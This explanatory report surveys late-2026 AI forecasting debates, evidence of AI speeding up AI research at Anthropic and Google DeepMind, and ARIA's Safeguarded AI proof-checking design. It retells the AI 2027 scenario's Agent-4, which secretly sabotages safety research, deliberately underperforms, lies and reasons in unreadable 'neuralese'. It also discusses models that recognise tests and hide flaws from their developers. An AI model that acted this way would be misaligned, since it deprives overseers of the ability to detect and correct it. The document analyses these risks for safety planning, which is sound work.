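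Since August, all these forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. They therefore estimate how much time a safer design has if nobody acts to extend it. That estimate has changed a lot. A team that planned around Lifland's median in December 2025 would have expected AI to be able to take over coding in six and a half years. By November 2026, Lifland thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers within about a year.

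### Criticisms and replies

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. A complicated model can fit past data well and still depend on a number that nobody can measure. METR's alternative has 8 parameters.

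The AI Futures Project conceded much of this in August. It called the disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth a "huge" weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, and gave more weight to coding uplift. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. They added that a subconscious bias towards their existing views might have affected their choice of parameters. That possibility makes the agreement weaker evidence, because the same few people estimated the inputs to all the methods.

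The newsletter Second Thoughts compared AI 2027 with events and pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the measured uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. Progress looked closer to the scenario mainly because other measures, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, had kept up better. One of the authors replied that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In August the AI Futures Project put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and said that uplift scored badly partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting point. METR's finding at Anthropic has since weakened the criticism, though it covers only one company.

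Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is being automated but doubts that superintelligence will follow that soon. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as more AI research. People who expect a longer wait think obstacles outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, will slow that step. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its result gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks extra compute for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. If it did, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7, and forecasts based on that number are too early.

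In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo argues that limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly once automated research speeds up. Neither side has direct evidence yet. The dispute matters for safer designs because a long gap between the two milestones would be a favourable time to build them. Researchers would have help from very capable AI, and AI that outperforms people in every field would still be some way off.

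### The slowdown ending

In March 2027 OpenBrain changes how its models reason, making them more capable but less safe. Until then they reason in a chain of thought, which is written text that people can read. Each token of text carries only about 17 bits of information, while the vectors inside the network contain thousands of numbers. OpenBrain starts feeding these vectors directly back into the model, which may pass on over a thousand times more information. *AI 2027* calls the result "neuralese" because people can't read it. When the scenario was written, no leading company was known to use the technique in its frontier models, but *AI 2027* forecast that the tradeoff would favour it by April 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, lists the AI systems' means of communication as one of the pivotal points in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

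By autumn OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which has goals its developers did not intend and is secretly sabotaging some safety research. Researchers notice that it does better on some of that work when they add random noise to the network, as if it had been deliberately underperforming. Probes of its internal activity also raise warnings. The evidence is inconclusive, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and the managers hesitate. In October 2027 someone leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

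The company brings in several dozen outside experts and now has five times as much expertise in alignment, the work of giving AI the intended goals. They isolate copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. Then they train Safer-1, which has to reason in English. The developers avoid rewarding its reasoning for looking good, because that could teach the model to hide what it is doing. *AI 2027* gives the following dates for the series.

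| Date | System | What people can check | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2027 | Agent-4 | Little, because it reasons in neuralese | 70 |
| October 2027 | Safer-1 | Its written reasoning, which reveals that it still has the wrong goals | 20 |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | Its written reasoning, which now shows the intended goals | Not given, but more capable than Safer-1 |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | Little directly, but Safer-2 can follow its reasoning | 200 |
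| April 2028 | Safer-4, a superintelligence | Safety arguments and tests written mostly by AI | Not given |

The safer design greatly slows research, which is less than a third as fast with Safer-1's help as with Agent-4's. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead. The government saves OpenBrain's position by ordering the other leading American companies to sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times the Chinese competitor's share.

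For this ending to happen, quite a lot has to go right:

- The warning signs must appear before Agent-4 has designed its successor.
- Someone must leak the memo, and the committee must then vote to slow down. One changed vote would have made it a tie.
- Safer-1's written reasoning must reflect how it really reaches its answers, without hidden codes.
- Safer-1, which still has the wrong goals, must do useful safety research under supervision.
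- Researchers must find a training method that gives Safer-2 the right goals, and find it by January.
- Safer-2 must judge Safer-3 correctly when people no longer can, and later systems must do the same for their successors.
- The government must concentrate the compute in time.
- The Chinese project must neither overtake OpenBrain nor provoke a war.

If these eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold about 43% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is about 17%. These probabilities are invented, and meeting one condition would make some of the others more likely, but the arithmetic shows how fragile such a plan is. AI 2027 describes the ending as a best guess at how people might "muddle through". It says the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and does not recommend it as a plan.

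### Whether months would be enough

OpenBrain takes about three months from the committee's vote to reach Safer-2 and six to reach Safer-4. The switch is this quick partly because Safer-1 is hardly a new design. It returns to the readable reasoning of 2025, so the company can skip most of the design stage and already knows how to train such a model at full size. With a design that nobody had yet built at frontier scale, a company would still have to do that work. Adoption in the scenario also takes only one committee vote.

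The other reason is the progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 20, three months of work equal five years at the unaided human pace. The same work would take 15 months at a multiplier of 4, which the superhuman coder provides in March 2027, and two and a half years at the scenario's late 2026 multiplier of 2. These figures assume that safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research, which is doubtful. An experiment can show fairly directly whether a model has become more capable, but a model with the wrong goals may behave well in every test.

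People must also check the results, because the plan depends on not trusting the AI systems completely. In the story, a day's work by Agent-3, the system before Agent-4, takes people several days to double-check. If a tenth of the five years' work has to go at human speed and the rest goes 20 times faster, the human part takes 6 months and the rest 2.7. The total is almost nine months instead of three, and OpenBrain's lead was two months when the work began.

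A company could therefore return to a design it already knows within months, provided AI can safely do most of the work, but inventing a new design and bringing it to the frontier would probably take longer. The most useful preparation would be to keep a readable model in working order, or never to give one up. The authors expect a better outcome if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, because wrong goals would then be much easier to notice.

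A real company might have more time than OpenBrain. In the scenario, 13 months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, even with the slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's December forecasts, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. That left a 40% chance of more than three years, which would be enough time for several projects as long as OpenBrain's.

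### How past forecasts fared

Most forecasters have moved their dates earlier as AI has improved. Sarma and colleagues found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their median date for the full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116. Such revisions suggest the earlier forecasts were too slow, though no one can yet check them against events. People who build AI tend to give earlier dates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the most bullish of them, at Anthropic and OpenAI, named years such as 2027 and 2028 for artificial general intelligence, while combined forecasts from two forecasting sites put the chance at 50% by 2030.

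If actual progress was 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* described, planners should treat the scenario's original dates as somewhat early, but they should also be wary of the late dates in older surveys.

At least one cautious forecast has not failed, however. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought AI was unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported this November, the 50% horizon would reach a month in mid-2027. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, as in the earlier example, it would reach a month in early 2028. Greenblatt's forecast could therefore still prove right or wrong.

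Longer-range forecasts have been wrong in both directions, as shown by predictions based on the compute of the human brain, which the AI Futures Project reviews. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was far too early. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and Cotra's more recent forecasts give much earlier dates. A later model by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

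All this is indirect evidence about the milestones that matter here. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to calibrate its methods. Nobody can yet check whether people who predict benchmark scores well also predict the automation of research well. The wording of a survey question can also shift the median answer for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey from the year before. Sarma and colleagues also call for independent teams to test the influential models, as scientists do with climate models.

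### The spread of views in late 2026

Expert views still range from months to decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, after AI had advanced rapidly in mathematics, he announced a much shorter forecast, in which AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

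Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. They differed most on the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil put it between 10% and 20%. Their main disagreement is whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of compute and data. Erdil thinks the current evidence is too weak to be confident that better AI researchers could keep finding large improvements without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not that they could.

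A safer design ready at the end of 2028 would have at least an 80% chance of arriving before such an explosion by Erdil's estimate, but a less than 50% chance by Kokotajlo's. A design ready in 2035 would still be more likely than not to precede full automation on Erdil's median, but would probably be too late if Patel is right about 2030. The spread in forecasts therefore matters most for slow projects, and even a median of 2040 gives some support to work that could finish within two years.

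Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They advise planners to choose in advance which observations would make them change course, rather than wait for agreement. Their examples include AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help, and evidence that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If frontier models can now do tasks of a working week at 50% reliability, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach three-week tasks in about 6 months. By about the middle of 2027, a group building a safer design would then need to revise any plan that assumed a long wait.

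## AI systems doing AI research, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In November 2026, forecasts moved to earlier dates, mainly because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. If AI progress as a whole runs twice as fast (a progress multiplier of 2), progress that would have taken 36 months takes 18. A safer design that needed 30 months would then be a year late instead of six months early, unless AI sped up that work too.

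The time available shrinks further if the multiplier keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress is now twice as fast as it used to be and that its pace doubles every year. The next T years then bring

2(2^T − 1) / ln 2

years' worth of progress at the old pace. This reaches 3 years when T is about 1.03, so the same 36 months of progress takes little more than 12.

The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November comes from models that AI had already helped to build, so a forecaster who halved it to account for AI's help would count that help twice.

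### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at the company between mid-August and the end of October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

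The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and that date. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means about as much progress in one year as previously in two. This result depends heavily on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

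The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. It concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Across that range, 36 months of progress at the old pace would take between 12 and 28 months. A year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had used a factor of 3 to mark an unprecedented acceleration.

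*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the same factor that Lifland and colleagues arrived at.

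Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers progress faster. METR, which had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

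Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that the result surprised its staff, who, Mowshowitz notes, had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers get done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal post written without access to the redacted evidence.

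A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half of the growth and AI speeds up only the algorithms, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the growth, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

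Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the rate of progress takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when progress is fast, so the labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by 10, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in a day. This would achieve more than having ten times as many researchers, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. If the effect compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

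Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, and in May METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

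### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to extra compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's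 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it made its next statements in its filings. At the start of November it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model, while the declaration concerns where the company's research is heading.

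If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the public found out almost four months later. At twice the old pace, AI would make nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time. A group that waits for a company's announcement before speeding up work on a safer design could lose that much time.

### Google DeepMind's result

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

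A company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research much. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% took no human time and the 88% took as much as before, each person could produce at most 14% more changes (1/0.88 ≈ 1.14). The true gain is probably larger, because a programmer may spend less time steering a change than writing it.

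Thomas Kwa of METR describes a related limit in a personal analysis of Anthropic's code output that some of his colleagues disagree with. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still requires as much of that work as before, they could only double their output even if coding took no time. If the amount of code more than doubles, either AI has sped up the other work too or much of the additional code is less valuable. As an example of less valuable code, the discussion of Kwa's post describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones only about as often.

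Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded less cautious a few weeks later. He told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He may have been describing a change since October, or using a looser standard than the company's study did. A company can also release models more often without making more progress per year.

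Even if Google DeepMind's October finding was correct, it adds little to the time available, because slow progress at one company doesn't stop a faster one from reaching the milestone. The finding matters more as a reason to doubt METR's estimate, since one might expect two companies with similar methods and resources to get similar benefits from AI. But Google DeepMind was reporting on itself, whereas METR was an outsider with access to Anthropic's data.

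### Targets for automated researchers

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most fields, and to work alone for days or weeks, by late 2026 or early 2027.

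The target date for the intern has passed. Altman's announcement included no test, so whether any company has met the goal depends on what people expect of an intern. In its essay "When AI builds itself", Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, which would cover much of an intern's work. But it also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals, which a full researcher does constantly. The essay treats this as the main difference between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

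OpenAI's second date is still more than a year away, and some forecasts now put the same event earlier. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that AI's judgement will improve as steadily as its ability to run experiments.

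### AI agents as safety researchers

AI help would do less harm to the schedules of safer designs if it sped up work on them as much as it sped up other AI research. Anthropic has tested part of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

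This is good evidence that AI can help improve a training method when researchers already know what is wrong and can measure it. Much of the work of scaling up a safer design is of this kind. The study does not show that agents could invent the design or recognise a failure that nobody had yet defined.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models have the judgement that AI research needs. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

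With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/92), or about 5 percentage points. A score of 60% is less than two standard errors above chance, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. The gap to the human estimate is more than three standard errors, so it is much harder to attribute to luck.

Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two recent models scored near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, even though it was roughly level with the best model on Epoch's index that month. A model can evidently become much more capable in general without getting better at choosing between research proposals, at least as experts judge them.

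### Why work with a checkable result speeds up more

An automatic check can supply the reward in training millions of times at little cost, whereas an expert's judgement is expensive and sometimes wrong.

Checking also helps after training, because the AI can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A program that recognises a correct answer can pick it out straight away. Without such a program, a person has to read 20 plausible answers, of which on average 18 are wrong, and might choose a wrong one.

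Safety research depends more on judgement than capabilities research does because its failures can be hard to see. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that developers notice when a capabilities experiment produces a weak model and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure might be irreversible.

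Whether a design is ready in time can depend on the balance between the two kinds of work. In the earlier example, the median time available was 3 years, the median time needed was 4 years, and the design had a 37% chance of being ready. Suppose AI halves the time available, makes checkable work on the design ten times as fast, and leaves the rest at human speed. The table keeps the original spreads and, as before, treats the time available and the time needed as independent.

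| Share of the work that is checkable | Median time needed | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 13% |
| 50% | 2.2 years | 33% |
| 56% | 2 years | 37% |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 63% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that AI help can either improve or worsen a design's prospects. With a tenfold speed-up, the break-even point is about 56% checkable work. People choosing between designs therefore have a reason to prefer one whose remaining problems a computer can check, even if it looks slower by today's standards.

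### Irving's case for theory

Irving argues that theoretical research on alignment may be unusually easy to automate. Models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. A computer can check the results of most of these steps, and the steps need far less compute than training a frontier model. AI's recent progress in mathematics, which led Patel to shorten his forecast, makes the argument more plausible.

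Irving co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution to try this, with mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists working alongside AI. It may aim for results short of a complete proof that a system is safe. For example, a theorem might show that one family of training algorithms overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not, so companies would know which to scale up and which to abandon. A proof that an approach cannot work could also justify a slowdown or shift effort to an alternative.

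Irving thinks companies have neglected theory because trial and error has worked so well. But every model tried so far has been less capable than people in important ways. Irving expects a sharp change when models surpass the people who supervise them, and researchers can study a mathematical model of that situation in advance.

Someone still has to judge whether a trained network meets a theorem's assumptions and whether the theorem addresses the right danger. If a system produced thousands of correct theorems, people would have to decide which ones matter, and *TASTE* suggests that AI is not yet much help with such decisions. Irving, however, thinks people overestimate how hard these "fuzzy" tasks are for AI. If he is right, AI will soon be good at other kinds of safety research too, and theory will lose some of its advantage. Capabilities research would speed up for the same reason.

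Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he accepts that it could take 10 to 20. Even if the shorter estimate is right, theory that depends on steps that take few resources and can be checked could produce results in time to influence which methods companies use. ARIA, a British research-funding agency, similarly came to expect that frontier models would supply the missing parts of its Safeguarded AI design.

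### Whether untrusted AI should design its successors

In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked companies not to use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation, and called doing so the most "crazy, dangerous bet" they were on track to make. Models often recognise when they are being tested, so one that seems honest and aligned may be pretending, and its developers would find this very hard to detect. If such a system designs its successor, it could pass on its own goals or hide flaws in work that people no longer fully understand.

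Wiblin expects companies to respond to this by having the AI monitor itself and feeling reassured when it reports nothing wrong. Irving says the companies plan to train the model to have a good character, develop ways for models to help supervise other models as both get stronger, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

The disagreement is partly about generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. Irving recalls Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, telling him in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would continue to behave well as it scaled up. Irving is less confident of this, partly because of a DeepMind project called Sparrow. The team had trained a model to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After they trained it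 to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write extremely racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much.

Those who see no faster route reply that a company that refuses AI help will fall behind one that accepts it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Critics of Bengio's alternative, an honest predictor without goals, similarly argue that frontier models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the predictor may arrive too late to matter.

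The table above shows how strong this reply is for a single group. If other developers' use of AI halves the time available, a group that refuses AI help has a 13% chance of finishing in time, compared with 33% if it accepts help on half the work. If a hidden flaw only made the design useless, accepting help would still be better unless the probability of such a flaw was above about 60%. But a flawed design that everyone trusts could be worse than no design, in which case a much smaller probability would justify refusing.

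Bengio, however, asks all companies to stop using untrusted AI to design new models. If they all did, the time available would return to 3 years and the chance to 37%, with no risk of AI introducing a flaw. In this example, the rule hurts a group's chances very little if everyone follows it, but a lot if the group follows it alone, so Bengio pairs his technical work with a call for international agreements. He also considers it irrational, with stakes this high and no better path in sight, not to try a promising design merely because it might not be ready in time.

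His objection also applies less to some kinds of AI help than to others. If people choose the statement to be proved and a reliable program checks the proof, they can rely on the result without trusting the AI that wrote it. A new training method can't be checked this way. People can test the model it produces, but a model that recognises the tests may pass them and behave differently afterwards.

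## Safeguarded AI, a British programme that changed course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to extend computer-checked proof from mathematics to AI that acts in the physical world. David Dalrymple, a software engineer also known as "davidad", designed the programme and ran it until 2026. In 2024 he wrote down how long such work could take and still be useful. AI then progressed faster than he expected, and ARIA changed the plan.

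*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) began with the limits of ordinary testing. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, but if they find none, prompts that nobody tried may still produce harmful results. To be 95% confident that a system causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, evaluators would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for uses that resemble the trials. A proof could cover every starting condition within a stated range, tested or not.

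### The gatekeeper design

Dalrymple called his design a gatekeeper. For a task such as balancing supply and demand on a power grid, it works in five steps:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, with help from AI. For a grid, this covers the physics of the lines, the demand for power, the weather and the ways equipment can fail. People review every change to the model, as programmers review code.
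2. Experts and the people affected decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. They write this down as a specification in the same formal language.
3. Developers adapt a frontier model into a neural network that does the task and is as easy as possible to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the network, acting in the modelled world, meets the specification.
5. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, people may deploy the network. If the specification fails in some situation, developers can use that situation for further training.

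The AI that helps with the first two steps stays at roughly human level, so experts can follow its work. The AI that searches for proofs can be far more capable than people, because the checker would reject a false proof. People still have to trust the model, the specification and the checker.

The design depends on proofs that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero or less in every permitted starting state and above zero in every dangerous one, and it never rises while the system runs. The system therefore can never reach a dangerous state. An AI may need a long search to find the function, but the checker only has to confirm those three properties.

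When a complete proof about a network isn't feasible, the system can check each action instead. Before the network acts, a verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If that check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check guarantees that it can make the grid safe. In a later version of the plan, Dalrymple also accepted some methods that only approach the right probability as they do more computation. This made the design more practical but weakened the guarantee.

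### A specification for harm

One of Dalrymple's examples limits the harm an AI may do compared with doing nothing. In words, the condition is

P( the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing ) < 1/10,000

The model compares two versions of the future that share the same weather, equipment failures and other chance events. The AI acts in only one of them. If nobody can put a probability on an event, the proof has to hold for every possibility in a stated range.

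Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid has 10,000 equally likely futures over the next year. In 300 of them, people come to harm whatever the AI does, so these do not count against it. In another 50, the AI prevents harm, but this does not count in its favour. In 2, it harms someone who would otherwise have been safe. The probability that the AI causes harm is 2 in 10,000, so it fails, even though it prevents harm in 25 times as many futures. A real proof would apply the same rule, but would derive a limit on the probability instead of counting cases.

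The baseline also matters. On a power grid, "doing nothing" could mean that nobody balances supply and demand, which would cause blackouts. Even a poor controller might then pass, because the people it harmed would have been harmed anyway. A better specification would compare the AI with the existing control system. The period matters too, because if the limit applies to each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a year can be as high as 3.6%. The checker cannot detect a badly chosen baseline or period, because it only compares the proof with the specification that people wrote.

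### Why competitors might wait 15 years

Dalrymple also had to explain why companies and governments would use only AI with such guarantees when unrestricted AI would earn them more. He argued that they might agree if the restricted systems could make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in less than 15 years, mainly by defending against rogue AI, and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

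These 15 years are how long competitors would hold back once they had agreed to do so, not the time available before a milestone. They would have to agree before anyone deployed dangerous unrestricted AI.

The argument rests on a game with two players, who each choose the safe or the mainstream route. Winning the race with unrestricted AI that has the intended goals is worth 1, losing to such an AI is worth 0.1, and an accident leaves both players with 0. The chance of an accident is 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with the safe design. A player who races alone wins 95% of the time. If the safe route restricts AI for T years, and restricted AI delivers a fraction α₀ of the usual value in that period, the value of the safe route is

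α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts each later year at 5.33%, the American interest rate of the time. Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would lead to T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, which gives α = 0.66. The table shows the first player's expected payoffs in that case.

| First player's choice | If the rival chooses the safe route | If the rival chooses the mainstream route |
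|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream route | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose the safe route, neither gains by switching, because 0.66 is more than 0.51, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. With these payoffs, a player should choose the safe route only if the rival is at least 57% likely to choose it too. Dalrymple expected outsiders to be more pessimistic even after a successful programme, with estimates of 13 years and 6%. Those figures raise the required likelihood to 87%, so the players would need a reliable way to check on each other.

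If restricted AI earns 5% of the value, the agreement is stable for up to about 14 years, close to Dalrymple's limit. The 5% makes little difference, since the limit would still be about 13 years if restricted AI earned nothing. The players' patience matters more. Players who discount the future at 10% a year would wait less than 8 years.

The most important assumption is the 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose 50% because it is the least confident position between the two outcomes, rather than estimating the chance from evidence. The next table shows the longest wait for which the agreement is stable at different values of that chance, with all other assumptions unchanged.

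| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Longest wait with 5% of the value | Longest wait with 17% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.2 years | 17.4 years |
| 25% | 5.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |

If the wait is 10 years and the players think an accident is only 10% likely, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dalrymple's appendix also shows the game becoming a prisoner's dilemma when accident risks are low. The plan therefore needed a faster and more profitable safe design, and it also needed competitors to believe that ordinary AI was very dangerous.

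### The decision to stop the machine-learning phase

ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a non-profit that would adapt frontier models for modelling, proof search and verifiable control. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals.

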